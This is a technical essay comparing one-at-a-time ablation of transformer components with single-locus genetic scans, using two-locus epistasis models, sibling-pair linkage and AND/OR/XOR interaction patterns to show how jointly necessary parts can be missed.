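# Single-component ablation and jointly necessary model circuits, compared with two-locus disease

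## Single-locus scans and single-component ablation

Researchers use ablation to find which parts of a neural network a behaviour depends on. They switch off one part, let the rest run as usual, and measure how much the behaviour changes, then restore that part before switching off the next. Geneticists have long searched for the causes of inherited disease in a similar way, testing one position in the genome at a time. They know that this method can miss the causes of a disease that depends on a combination of variants at two positions, because each variant alone may be equally common in sick and healthy people. The question is whether ablating one part of a network at a time can similarly miss parts that matter only in combination.

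### Loci, genotypes and penetrance

A locus is a position in the genome. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* defines an allele as one of two or more versions of the DNA sequence at such a position. A person inherits two alleles at each locus, one from each parent. At a locus with only two possible alleles, B and b, a person's genotype is therefore BB, Bb or bb. Geneticists call BB and bb homozygous and Bb heterozygous.

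Allele frequencies determine genotype frequencies as long as people choose partners without regard to the locus and nothing else, such as natural selection or migration, disturbs the proportions. Suppose B makes up a share p of all the copies in a population and b makes up the remaining share q. A person's genotype is then like two independent draws from the pool, which gives the Hardy-Weinberg frequencies of p² for BB, 2pq for Bb and q² for bb. If p is 0.1, these are 1%, 18% and 81%, so nearly everyone who carries B has only one copy.

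Cordell (2002), in *Epistasis*, a review of how genes interact, defines penetrance as the probability of developing the disease given the genotype. Two loci have nine combined genotypes, so a table of nine penetrances fully describes their joint effect. In one of Cordell's examples, a person develops the disease only with at least one copy of allele A at the first locus and at least one copy of allele B at the second. The penetrance is then 1 in four cells of the table and 0 in the other five.

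A geneticist who can see only the first locus cannot tell which carriers of A will fall ill. If allele B has a frequency of 0.1 and the two loci vary independently, 19% of the people who carry A fall ill, because 19% of them also carry B. This 19% is the marginal penetrance, which is the penetrance at one locus averaged over the genotype frequencies at the other. Familial pulmonary arterial hypertension, a disease of the lung arteries, may follow a similar pattern. Mutations in the gene BMPR2 cause it but show only 20% penetrance, and Hodge, Hager and Greenberg (2016), in *Using Linkage Analysis to Detect Gene-Gene Interactions*, report evidence that a second locus affects which carriers get sick.

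A search of single loci would detect both of these diseases. In Cordell's example, people without A never fall ill and people with it often do, which is a large difference. The search fails for other tables, where the average disease risk is the same for all three genotypes at each locus.

### What the genetic scans test

An association scan compares people who have a disease with people who do not, usually unrelated to one another. It tests many markers (positions where people commonly differ and which a laboratory can read cheaply) to see whether alleles or genotypes have different frequencies in the two groups. *Using omics approaches to understand pulmonary diseases* puts the number of markers at more than a million. At the usual significance level of 0.05, that many tests would produce thousands of false positives, so geneticists divide the level by a million and require a p-value below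 5 × 10⁻⁸. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* points out that this stricter threshold misses many true signals. A marker that passes is correlated with the disease but may not cause it. NHGRI's *Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS)* describes the usual next step as a search for nearby variants that contribute directly to the disease.

A linkage scan uses families to test whether the stretch of chromosome around a marker is inherited along with the disease. It doesn't matter which allele is inherited with the disease, and the allele may differ from family to family. Because relatives inherit long stretches of chromosome together, about 300 markers cover the whole genome, according to *The Genetic Basis of Graves' Disease*. The result at each marker is a LOD score, the base-10 logarithm of how many times likelier the family data are if the marker and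 disease are linked than if they are not. Geneticists look for a score above 3.3, which means roughly 2,000 times likelier. In the simplest form of the analysis, used in *Segregation and linkage analysis for longitudinal measurements of a quantitative trait*, researchers analyze each marker separately.

Hodge and colleagues, who work on linkage methods and argue for them, write that association detects alleles that raise risk only slightly, while linkage detects little besides genes of major effect. That difference matters less here than the fact that both methods score each locus separately and, in their standard versions, ignore the genotype everywhere else.

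### Heads, neurons and circuits

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, treat the stream as a communication channel that runs through the whole model. Every part reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back. Because the parts only add to the stream, anything written early can influence any later part.

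Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks do most of the reading and writing. An attention head determines which other tokens matter for the current one and copies information from them. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review early work that found heads with recognisable jobs, such as linking a verb to its object ("baked" to "cake"). An MLP block handles each token separately and contains thousands of neurons, each of which produces a single number. Some researchers work instead with learned features, which are patterns of activity that a second network has learned to pick out. Heads, MLP blocks, neurons and learned features are all called components. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

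A circuit is a small subset of a model's components, and the connections among them, that causes a particular behaviour. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) searched for one using sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful". Replacing "successful" with "available" makes "he" refer to George instead of Paul. They traced this word's influence on how the model resolves the pronoun to a fairly small group of attention heads.

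### Ablation, patching and attribution

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so removing a component requires replacing its output with something else. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resampled ablation uses its output on some other input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because an activation of zero has no special meaning in the network. Kadem and Zheng add that the mean is less likely to push the model into states that never occur in normal operation.

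The choice of replacement value matters more when the researcher replaces more of the model. *Through the Looking Glass* tested all three options on the components that its "lens", a method for finding the parts behind a given prediction, had identified as necessary. Replacing those components gave a necessity score of 81% with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. When the experiment kept them and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The choice should therefore have fairly little effect when a researcher ablates a single component, since only one part in hundreds carries an artificial value, but it can affect the results when they ablate half the model.

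Removing any group of components, relevant or not, is also likely to make a model somewhat worse because the model loses capacity. Li and Subramani therefore compare the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random group of the same size and mix of heads and blocks.

Two ideas related to ablation will also matter. Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from a run on a different prompt. This can show, for instance, which components carry the information that distinguishes "The Colosseum is in" from "The Louvre is in". An attribution score measures how much one component contributes to the output. Researchers often estimate these scores from gradients (the rates at which the output responds to tiny changes inside the network) because this scores every component at once instead of requiring a separate run for each.

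### One test per part

Geneticists and network researchers thus both test each part separately, study further the parts that show an effect, and drop the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda describe exploratory patching as typically a sweep through the model, one component at a time. Kadem and Zheng recount a well-known example from 2019, in which Michel and colleagues removed each of the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT in turn and found that most contributed very little.

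Testing components or markers one at a time takes far fewer tests than testing them in pairs. A model with 1,188 heads and blocks needs 1,188 single ablations but has about 705,000 pairs. For 350,208 neurons the number of pairs is about 61 billion, and for a million genetic markers about 500 billion. Geneticists who want to study interactions often reduce the number of tests by screening markers individually first. Hodge and colleagues describe testing a million markers singly, keeping perhaps the 1,000 that reach significance, and then testing a pair only if both its markers passed alone, which leaves about half a million pairs.

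A locus or model component tested alone can show no detectable effect for two reasons. Its effect may be real but too small for the amount of data, in which case more people or more prompts will solve the problem. Or its effect alone may be exactly zero because of how it combines with another part, in which case no amount of data helps. Cordell describes a milder version of this problem in genetics, where one locus masks the effect of another and the power to detect the masked locus is likely to fall.

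Both methods test one part at a time, but they differ in whether the other parts vary. In an association scan, the rest of the genome varies from person to person, so a locus's score is an average over many genetic backgrounds. In a single ablation, every other component is always present and working.

### Two ways to miss a pair

Because of that difference, "missing a pair" can mean two things. One is missing an exclusive-or (XOR) dependence, in which the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. For example, many staircases have a lamp with switches at the top and bottom, and the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Someone who records only the top switch's position and whether the lamp is on in a thousand houses will find no relation between them if the bottom switch is up half the time. But anyone who flips the top switch will see the light change.

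The other is redundancy. Two bulbs light one room, and either is bright enough to read by. With either one unscrewed, a reader can carry on, so anyone testing the bulbs one at a time would conclude that the room needs neither. A survey of many rooms with randomly failing bulbs would do better, because the first bulb is out in every dark room but works in many lit ones. Testing one part at a time therefore catches the staircase switches but misses the bulbs, and the survey does the reverse.

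Network researchers have mostly worried about redundancy, because language models contain backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when researchers measure each component separately in the intact model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace most of the gaps in published circuits to redundancy in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*.

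The two bulbs are a jointly necessary set, meaning that removing all the components in the set abolishes a behaviour, but removing any smaller part of it does not. A bulb and the fuse on its circuit are not such a set when the bulb is the only one in the room, because removing either is enough to make the room dark. The staircase switches are not one either, because flipping one puts the lamp out and flipping both leaves it on. Three bulbs, any one of which would light the room, form a jointly necessary set that even a test of every pair would miss.

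Other fields have their own names for the idea. Biologists who model metabolism call a group of reactions a minimal cut set if knocking out the whole group abolishes a function and knocking out any smaller part of it does not. *Exploiting the pathway structure of metabolism to reveal high-order epistasis* calls a reaction in such a group of size k "k-essential". When the parts are genes, none of them essential alone, and the function is survival, the group is called a synthetic lethal. *Minimal cut sets in metabolic networks* treats the search for synthetic lethals as a search for minimal cut sets. Engineers also use "minimal cut set" for combinations of failures that make a system fail, and call a set with one member a single point of failure.

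Fault trees and work on neural network circuits use opposite gate names for redundancy, which can mislead a reader who knows only the circuits. A fault tree charts how small failures add up to a large one. It shows a redundant design as an AND gate because, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains, all the replicas must fail before the system does. Heimersheim and Nanda call the same arrangement an OR gate because either component is enough for the model to work. Work on circuits labels gates by what has to function, so the two bulbs are an OR gate.

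## Two-locus diseases that show no effect at either locus

A single-locus scan misses a locus when its three genotypes have the same average risk. Whether they do depends on how the two loci act together and on how common each genotype is at the other locus. Because genotype frequencies can differ between populations, the same two genes can show no single-locus effect in one population and a clear effect in another.

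### From nine penetrances to three

*A Complete Enumeration and Classification of Two-Locus Disease Models* (Li and Reich, 1999) arranges the nine penetrances in a table, with first-locus genotypes as rows and second-locus genotypes as columns. A and B are the risk alleles.

| | bb | bB | BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| **aa** | f₁₁ | f₁₂ | f₁₃ |
| **aA** | f₂₁ | f₂₂ | f₂₃ |
| **AA** | f₃₁ | f₃₂ | f₃₃ |

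The marginal penetrance of a first-locus genotype is the weighted average of its row. For aa it is

P(bb) × f₁₁ + P(bB) × f₁₂ + P(BB) × f₁₃.

Averaging the columns in the same way gives the marginal penetrances at the second locus. The formula assumes that the two loci vary independently, as loci on different chromosomes normally do.

If the three row averages are equal, sick and healthy people have the three first-locus genotypes in the same proportions, so an association scan has no effect to detect at that locus. Geneticists call interaction between loci epistasis, and they call it pure when the averages are equal at every locus involved.

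### Li and Reich's catalogue

The simplest tables contain only zeros and ones, so a person's two genotypes determine whether they get the disease. There are 2⁹, or 512, such tables, but many are equivalent because they differ only by a swap of the two loci or of the allele names at either one. Li and Reich count 102 tables that remain distinct under these swaps, and 51 if "sick" and "healthy" can also be swapped. One of the 51 is the trivial table in which nobody gets the disease, and two depend on a single locus, which leaves 48 that involve both.

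Each table has a number, which comes from reading its nine entries row by row as a binary number. Five of them matter here.

| Model | aa row | aA row | AA row | Who gets the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 | people who are both AA and BB |
| M78 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 | people who are AA or BB, but not both |
| M113 | 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 | people who are aA or BB, but not both |
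| M170 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 | people who are heterozygous at exactly one locus |
| M84 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | people with exactly two risk alleles out of four |

Li and Reich classify M78, M113 and M170 as exclusive-or models. Geneticists once used M78 to model handedness, and Li and Reich sketch a mechanism for M170. In this mechanism, neither allele at a locus is harmful by itself, but the proteins made from the two alleles interfere with each other, so heterozygotes would fall ill. If a second locus worked the same way and the two interferences cancelled out, people heterozygous at both loci would be healthy. Li and Reich concede that many of their tables may not describe any real disease.

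### When an exclusive-or hides both loci

In M170, suppose that both alleles at each locus are equally common, so that the genotype frequencies are 25%, 50% and 25%. A person with genotype aa or AA falls ill if they are bB, which has a probability of 50%. A person with genotype aA falls ill if they are bb or BB, which also has a probability of 50%. Every marginal penetrance at both loci is 0.5, although the two genotypes together determine the disease with certainty. A test of either locus alone therefore cannot detect its role in the disease, however large the sample.

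With allele frequencies of 0.1, the first locus does show an effect on its own. Only 18% of people are heterozygous at the second locus, so the marginal penetrances at the first are 0.18, 0.82 and 0.18. Half of the sick are heterozygous at the first locus, against about 5% of the healthy, so an association scan that compared genotypes would find it easily.

The general rule is short. Let h be the share of people who are heterozygous at the second locus. Homozygotes at the first locus then have an average risk of h, and heterozygotes have an average risk of 1 − h. The contrast between them is

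(1 − h) − h = 1 − 2h,

which is zero only when h is exactly one half. Under Hardy-Weinberg proportions h equals 2p(1 − p), and this reaches one half only at an allele frequency of 0.5.

The first locus's own allele frequency does not appear in the formula. If A has a frequency of 0.5 and B a frequency of 0.1, the first locus shows a contrast of 0.64, and the second shows none because the two alleles at its partner locus are equally common.

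An exact balance would be very unlikely, but the effect is hard to detect even some way from it. Substituting 2p(1 − p) for h turns the contrast into (1 − 2p)², which shrinks quickly as p approaches 0.5. The contrast is 0.16 at an allele frequency of 0.3, 0.04 at 0.4 and 0.01 at 0.45. If both loci have an allele frequency of 0.4, a study that compares the share of heterozygotes among patients and healthy people needs about 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing the genome-wide threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. At 0.45 it needs about 200,000 in each group.

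The other two exclusive-or models follow the same rule, with h replaced by the frequency of the relevant condition at the partner locus. In M78 that condition is homozygosity for the risk allele, which has a frequency of p². At p = 0.1 the marginal penetrances are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99, so each locus looks almost exactly like an ordinary recessive disease gene. Neither locus shows an effect when p² is one half, at an allele frequency of about 0.71. In M113, the first locus shows no effect when B has a frequency of 0.71, and the second shows none when A has a frequency of 0.5.

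When every penetrance is 0 or 1 and genotypes are in Hardy-Weinberg proportions, only an exclusive-or table can show no effect at either locus. Every column must have the same average penetrance. If all the entries in one column were identical, that average would be 0 or 1, and nobody or everybody would be sick. Each column must therefore contain both a 0 and a 1. In each row, a set of second-locus genotypes has the disease. These sets must have equal total frequency, and in every column at least two rows must disagree. Under Hardy-Weinberg proportions, only a set and its complement meet these conditions, each covering half the population, so half the population has the disease.

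As with the staircase switches, the lack of effect at the first locus depends on averaging over the second. M170 gives a first-locus table of 1, 0, 1 among people who are bB and 0, 1, 0 among everyone else.

### When both loci are necessary

In M1, the disease also depends on a combination, because a person must be homozygous for the risk allele at both loci. With allele frequencies of 0.1, the marginal penetrances are 0, 0 and 0.01, since only 1% of people with genotype AA are also BB. The effect of the second locus appears only as low penetrance at the first, as may happen in familial pulmonary arterial hypertension.

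Every patient with this disease is AA, compared with 1% of everyone else, so ten patients would be enough to make the locus unmistakable, even though the marginal penetrance of AA is only 1%. Finding the patients would be the hard part, because the disease affects one person in 10,000.

A disease caused by a combination of two loci can therefore still show an effect at each locus. In M1 the risk allele is never protective, whatever the genotype at the other locus, so averaging over that locus shrinks the effect but cannot cancel it. In M170 the same change of genotype makes some people sick and others healthy, depending on the other locus, so the average effect can be zero.

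### Pure epistasis with intermediate risks

Real genotypes seldom guarantee a disease. Once penetrances can take any value between 0 and 1, pure epistasis no longer requires half the population to be sick or the allele frequencies to take special values. Urbanowicz, Kiralis and colleagues (2012), in *GAMETES*, a paper on software that generates such tables, give an example in which the common allele has a frequency of 0.6 at one locus and 0.5 at the other:

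| | BB (25%) | Bb (50%) | bb (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AA (36%)** | 0.266 | 0.764 | 0.664 | 0.614 |
| **Aa (48%)** | 0.928 | 0.398 | 0.733 | 0.614 |
| **aa (16%)** | 0.456 | 0.927 | 0.147 | 0.614 |
| **Average** | 0.614 | 0.614 | 0.614 | |

Someone who knows both genotypes can put a person's risk anywhere from 15% to 93%. Someone who knows only one of them learns nothing.

Once the overall prevalence is set, four suitably placed entries in such a table determine the other five, but those four cannot take just any values. Urbanowicz and colleagues note that lowering the 0.398 in the middle to 0.37, with the other three chosen entries unchanged, would make the entry below it greater than 1.

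Nine penetrances drawn at random would almost never satisfy the conditions exactly, and a table that does generally stops doing so if the allele frequencies change. *A classification and characterization of two-locus, pure, strict, epistatic models* (Urbanowicz, Granizo-Mackenzie and colleagues, 2014) treats these models as a worst case for testing search methods and describes them as unlikely to be common in nature.

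Culverhouse, Reich and colleagues (2001), in *Limits of epistatic models displaying no marginal effects*, calculated how much of a disease such an interaction could explain, measured as heritability, the share of the variation in who gets sick that genotypes account for. They found models with two, three or four loci that have no single-locus effect and a heritability of 100%. The maximum heritability is lower for rarer diseases. Two-locus models can reach 50% only if more than about 20% of people have the disease. That threshold falls to about 5% for three loci and about 2% for four.

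A simple family of penetrance tables shows where the two-locus limit comes from. Both loci have allele frequencies of one half, and the disease has a prevalence of K, which can be at most 25%. The penetrances down the diagonal are 4K, 2K and 4K, and all others are zero. Each row averages to K, because a quarter of 4K and half of 2K are both K. The heritability of this disease is 2K/(1 − K), which is 50% at a prevalence of 20% but only about 2% at a prevalence of 1%. A rare disease can still have a purely epistatic cause, but such a pair of loci would explain very little of the variation in who gets it.

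Culverhouse and colleagues concluded in 2001 that an association scan might miss many of the genes behind complex diseases, no matter how dense the markers or how large the sample. The human genome sequence had just made such scans look like the obvious next step.

### Pure and strict epistasis

With three or more loci, a smaller group of them may also predict the disease. Urbanowicz and colleagues call epistasis strict when the full set of loci predicts the disease but no smaller group of two or more does, and nested when some smaller group also interacts. A purely epistatic pair is always strict, because it contains no smaller group, only single loci that show no effect.

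A three-locus disease could affect people who are heterozygous at an odd number of the loci. If all allele frequencies are one half, knowing a person's genotype at one or two of the loci leaves the risk at 50%, because the remaining genotypes determine whether the count is odd. The epistasis is pure and strict, and even a test of every pair of loci would find no effect.

In other three-locus models, which are pure but nested, no single locus has an effect but some pairs do. *An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* (Setsirichok, Tienboon and colleagues, 2013) tested a search method on simulated diseases with two, three or four interacting loci, all with allele frequencies of 0.5 and no single-locus effects. The method examines pairs, but it could recover most of the loci in the larger interactions because some of the pairs within them had detectable effects. A pure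 model rules out a search of single loci, but it must also be strict, with no effect in any pair, to rule out building up from pairs.

### Do linkage scans fail too?

Everything so far concerns association. Li and Reich make a stronger claim, about linkage, for a modified version of M84 in which people heterozygous at both loci have a penetrance of 0.5 instead of 1. Each marginal penetrance is 0.25 when all the alleles are equally common. They cite Wayne Frankel and Nicholas Schork's 1996 commentary "Who's afraid of epistasis?" and conclude that there is "no marginal linkage signal at all".

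That is correct for one way of doing linkage analysis. Calculating a LOD score requires a penetrance for each genotype at the locus. If the analyst enters 0.25 for all three genotypes, disease is independent of genotype in the calculation, so the data are equally likely with or without linkage and the LOD score is zero for any family. But that zero comes from the penetrances the analyst entered. The score would be zero even if every sick relative had inherited the same stretch of chromosome.

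Another kind of linkage analysis needs no penetrances. The researcher collects pairs of siblings who both have the disease and counts how many alleles they share at a marker. An allele is shared if both siblings inherited the same parental copy. By chance, siblings share no alleles a quarter of the time, one half the time and both a quarter of the time. If siblings with the disease share more than that, something near the marker probably affects the disease.

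M170 is easier to work out. We again assume that all alleles are equally common, so all that matters at a locus is whether a person is heterozygous.

Siblings who inherit the same two parental copies of a locus have the same genotype there. If they have one copy or none in common, each has at least one copy that the other did not inherit, and that copy is equally likely to carry either allele, whatever the other sibling's genotype. Whether one sibling is heterozygous then gives no information about whether the other is.

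Now consider what happens at the first locus:

- If the siblings share fewer than two alleles there, their disease risks are independent. The probability that both are sick is 1/2 × 1/2, or 4/16.
- If they share both alleles there, both can be sick only if they are also alike at the second locus. They are certain to be alike in the quarter of cases where they share both alleles at that locus, and have an even chance in the other three quarters, which makes 5/8 in total. Half of these matching pairs have the combination that causes the disease, so the probability that both are sick is 5/16.

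Weighting 4/16, 4/16 and 5/16 by the usual sharing frequencies of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 gives a ratio of 4 to 8 to 5. Pairs of sick siblings therefore share zero, one and two alleles with probabilities 4/17, 8/17 and 5/17, so they share both alleles 29% of the time instead of the usual 25%.

The modified M84 takes a little more work. A quarter of patients are aa and BB, a quarter are AA and bb, and half are heterozygous at both loci. At either locus alone, these are the same proportions as in the population, which is why association fails. The risk to a patient's sibling, though, depends on how many alleles the two share at the first locus:

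| Patient's genotype | Share of patients | Sibling's risk, sharing 0 | Sharing 1 | Sharing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa and BB, or AA and bb | 1/2 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 9/16 |
| aA and bB | 1/2 | 4/16 | 4/16 | 5/16 |
| All patients | 1 | 4/16 | 5/16 | 7/16 |

The 9/16, for example, is the probability of disease for a sibling who shares both alleles at the first locus with a patient who is aa and BB. That sibling is also aa, and gets the disease only if they are also BB. The probability that they are BB is 1 if they share both alleles at the second locus, 1/2 if they share one and 1/4 if they share none. Weighting these by how often siblings share two, one or no alleles gives 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/16, or 9/16.

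Weighting the bottom row by 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 gives probabilities of 4/21, 10/21 and 7/21 that a sick pair shares zero, one or two alleles. A third of sick pairs share both alleles, well above the quarter expected by chance. So the locus produces a linkage signal even though its marginal penetrances are all equal.

Culverhouse, Suarez and colleagues (2002), in *A perspective on epistasis*, reach the same conclusion for the whole class of models. Association methods have no power to detect purely epistatic loci when they test each locus individually, but these loci do increase allele sharing between affected siblings, so a linkage scan could find the regions that contain them. The transmission/disequilibrium test also fails because, although it uses family data, it measures whether parents pass one particular allele to their affected children more often than the other.

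### Why siblings reveal what populations hide

An association scan tests whether a particular allele is more common among the sick. In M170, the genotype at the first locus that goes with disease differs between families. If the siblings are all homozygous at the second locus, the sick ones are heterozygous at the first. If they are all heterozygous at the second, the sick ones are homozygous at the first. These opposite effects cancel out in a population average. But in both kinds of family the sick siblings resemble each other at the first locus, which is what allele sharing measures.

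Geneticists describe these diseases by dividing the variation in risk between genotypes into variance components, some due to each locus and some due to interaction. Each locus contributes an additive component, from the effect of each extra copy of an allele, and a dominance component, from heterozygotes' risk not being halfway between that of the two homozygotes. Interaction has corresponding components, such as additive-by-additive and dominance-by-dominance. In a purely epistatic disease, all the single-locus components are zero.

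Interaction makes relatives alike only to the extent that they share alleles at both loci. Siblings share half their alleles at the second locus on average, and share both copies a quarter of the time, whether or not anyone measures that locus. As a result, some of the interaction variance appears at the first locus. For the two models here, if siblings share both alleles at the first locus, the chance that both are sick rises by half the additive-by-additive variance plus a quarter of the dominance-by-dominance variance. If they share one allele, it rises by a quarter of the additive-by-additive variance.

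In the modified M84, both interaction components are 1/16. The chance that two unrelated people are both sick is also 1/16, or 4/64. Sharing one allele raises this chance by 1/64, and sharing two raises it by 3/64. The chances for zero, one and two shared alleles are therefore 4/64, 5/64 and 7/64, the same 4:5:7 ratio as before. M170 has only a dominance-by-dominance component, of 1/4, so sharing a single allele makes no difference in that model.

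Purcell and Sham (2004), in *Epistasis in Quantitative Trait Locus Linkage Analysis*, found a similar result for traits that vary continuously, such as height. In their models of sibling pairs, a single-locus analysis can detect a locus with no main effect if it interacts with an unmeasured locus, because the additive component of the analysis absorbs part of the interaction.

The leak shrinks quickly in more distant relatives, who share less at the second locus. In the modified M84, a sick parent raises a person's risk by 25%, while a sick grandparent raises it by only about 6%. *Linkage strategies for genetically complex traits. I. Multilocus models* (Risch, 1990) shows that for a single gene, or for several whose effects add up, the excess risk halves with each further degree of relationship. A faster fall is a sign of interaction, and Risch saw one in data on schizophrenia. The effect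 is more extreme in M170, where a sick sibling changes a person's risk but a sick parent does not, because a parent and child never share both parental copies.

### How many sibling pairs would it take?

A signal that exists in principle might still be too weak to use. The table below gives the number of affected sibling pairs needed to reach a LOD score of 3.3, the usual genome-wide standard, assuming the researcher can determine sharing perfectly and calculates the score from the true sharing probabilities. The table includes M1, with allele frequencies of 0.1, for comparison.

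| Model | Share 0 | Share 1 | Share 2 | Pairs for an even chance | Pairs for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No linkage | 25% | 50% | 25% | – | – |
| M170 | 24% | 47% | 29% | about 1,500 | about 2,350 |
| Modified M84 | 19% | 48% | 33% | about 360 | about 560 |
| M1 | 1% | 17% | 83% | about 10 | about 14 |

The studies required are large, but not unreasonably so. Todorov, Borecki and Rao (1997), in *Linkage analysis of complex traits using affected sibpairs*, considered a two-locus disease that affects 10% of people and is 1.5 times as common among patients' siblings. They calculated that about 1,500 affected sibling pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting at least one of the two genes at a significance level of 0.0001, whatever the underlying model.

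Pure epistasis has an unexpected advantage here, because each locus reflects the entire increase in risk to siblings, whereas two genes that acted separately would divide it between them. Siblings who share no alleles at one of the loci have no more risk than strangers, since the interaction contributes nothing without that locus. The increase is 31% in the modified M84 and 6% in M170, which explains most of the difference between their rows. Risch identifies this relative risk as the critical quantity for the power of such studies.

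The signal also doesn't fade as the disease becomes rarer. Apart from a swap of allele names, the modified M84 is the earlier diagonal table with a prevalence of 25%. Scaling all its penetrances down by the same factor leaves the sharing probabilities unchanged. If only 1% of people had the disease, the two loci would explain about 2% of the variation in who gets it, and association tests would still detect neither locus. 360 affected pairs would still give an even chance of finding each locus, though the pairs would be much harder to collect.

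In practice nobody knows the true penetrances, so analysts often began by fitting a single-gene model to the pattern of disease in families and then used its penetrances in a LOD-score analysis to look for linkage. Dizier, Babron and Clerget-Darpoux (1996), in *Conclusions of LOD-score analysis for family data generated under two-locus models*, found that for some two-locus diseases this procedure could miss the linkage, and that the sibling-pair method had noticeably more power. Durner, Vieland and Greenberg (1999), in *Further evidence for the increased power of LOD scores*, simulated the same models again and defended the LOD score, which they regard as the more powerful method whenever its assumed penetrances are even approximately correct. The limiting case is a locus whose average penetrances are equal for every genotype. Those averages are correct, but a LOD-score analysis that uses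 them cannot detect linkage.

Even a linkage signal at each locus would not show that the two loci interact. Vieland and Huang, in *Two-locus heterogeneity cannot be distinguished from two-locus epistasis*, prove that data on affected sibling pairs cannot, in general, distinguish two genes that act together from two that cause the disease independently. Purcell and Sham reach a similar conclusion from the variance components. The single-locus components absorb part of the interaction, so a formal test for interaction has little power. This absorption makes a purely epistatic locus detectable but also makes it look like an ordinary locus.

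## AND, OR and XOR patterns under ablation

An association scan averages over genotypes at the partner locus, but a single ablation always leaves the partner component working. What an ablation can detect therefore depends on how the two components combine, and with only two components the possibilities are easy to list.

### Four patterns for two components

Suppose a behaviour depends on components A and B. Let a be 1 when A is intact and 0 when it is ablated, define b likewise for B, and let f(a,b) be the strength of the behaviour.

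| Pattern | Intact, f(1,1) | A ablated, f(0,1) | B ablated, f(1,0) | Both ablated, f(0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AND** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **OR** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **XOR** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Addition** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Ablating one component of the intact model changes the output under AND, XOR and addition. It doesn't change the output under OR, because the other component is enough to produce it. Ablating both components changes the output under OR but not under XOR, where the output is 0 both before and after. Someone who ablates a whole layer at once could therefore overlook an XOR pair inside it.

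XOR looks odd as a description of a working model, because the behaviour is absent until one component is ablated. Its complement, XNOR, is more natural. The behaviour is present in the intact model, disappears when either component is ablated alone, and returns when both are ablated. The XOR effects below apply to XNOR with their signs reversed.

### The interaction term

The interaction term is the effect of a joint ablation minus the sum of the two single-ablation effects. If an effect is the drop in output from the intact model, the term equals

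f(0,1) + f(1,0) − f(1,1) − f(0,0).

| Pattern | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AND** | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **OR** | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| **XOR** | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| **Addition** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The effects of ablating each component alone add up to 2 under AND and 0 under OR, although ablating both together has an effect of 1 in either case. Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that their search for attention heads has this limitation, because intervening on one head at a time over-counts heads that act together and under-counts heads that can replace one another.

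Some researchers call a pair of components synergistic if together they achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone, and redundant if they achieve less. These labels suit AND and OR but not XOR. An XOR pair counts as extremely redundant, although neither component can substitute for the other, and its mirror image counts as extremely synergistic.

The pattern also depends on the threshold for counting the behaviour as present. If the two components' effects add, the output is 1 with both intact, 0.5 with either one removed and 0 with both removed. A threshold of 0.75 then gives an AND pattern, and a threshold of 0.25 gives an OR pattern. No threshold gives an XOR pattern, because removing a component never raises the output.

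Chen and colleagues sorted the connections between components in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, into AND, OR and addition gates, then removed either one or two connections into the same component. Removing two connections changed the model's predictions about as much as removing one for AND gates, but much more for addition gates. Removing a single connection from an OR gate had little effect. This result follows partly from the sorting method, which counted a connection as OR only if the search that started from the intact model had failed to find it. The scheme has no XOR gate. Chen and colleagues state that their three gates can represent any circuit, but these gates cannot produce XOR unless some component lowers the output.

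### When the partner works only some of the time

Researchers can also ablate components at random and average over many runs. Let r be the keep rate, the probability that B is working. The average effect of having A is then

r × [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] + (1 − r) × [f(1,0) − f(0,0)].

The first bracket is the effect of A when B works, and the second is its effect when B does not. Substituting the values from the first table gives:

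- AND: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0 = r
- OR: r × 0 + (1 − r) × 1 = 1 − r
- XOR: r × (−1) + (1 − r) × 1 = 1 − 2r
- Addition: 1/2 at every keep rate

*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) derives the same results for logic gates whose inputs are 1 with a given probability, except that its measure ignores the sign of the effect.

Four common tests correspond to different choices of r:

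| Test | Keep rate | AND | OR | XOR | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate one component of the intact model | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Restore one component of a fully ablated model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ablate the others at random, half the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average over all keep rates (Shapley value) | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

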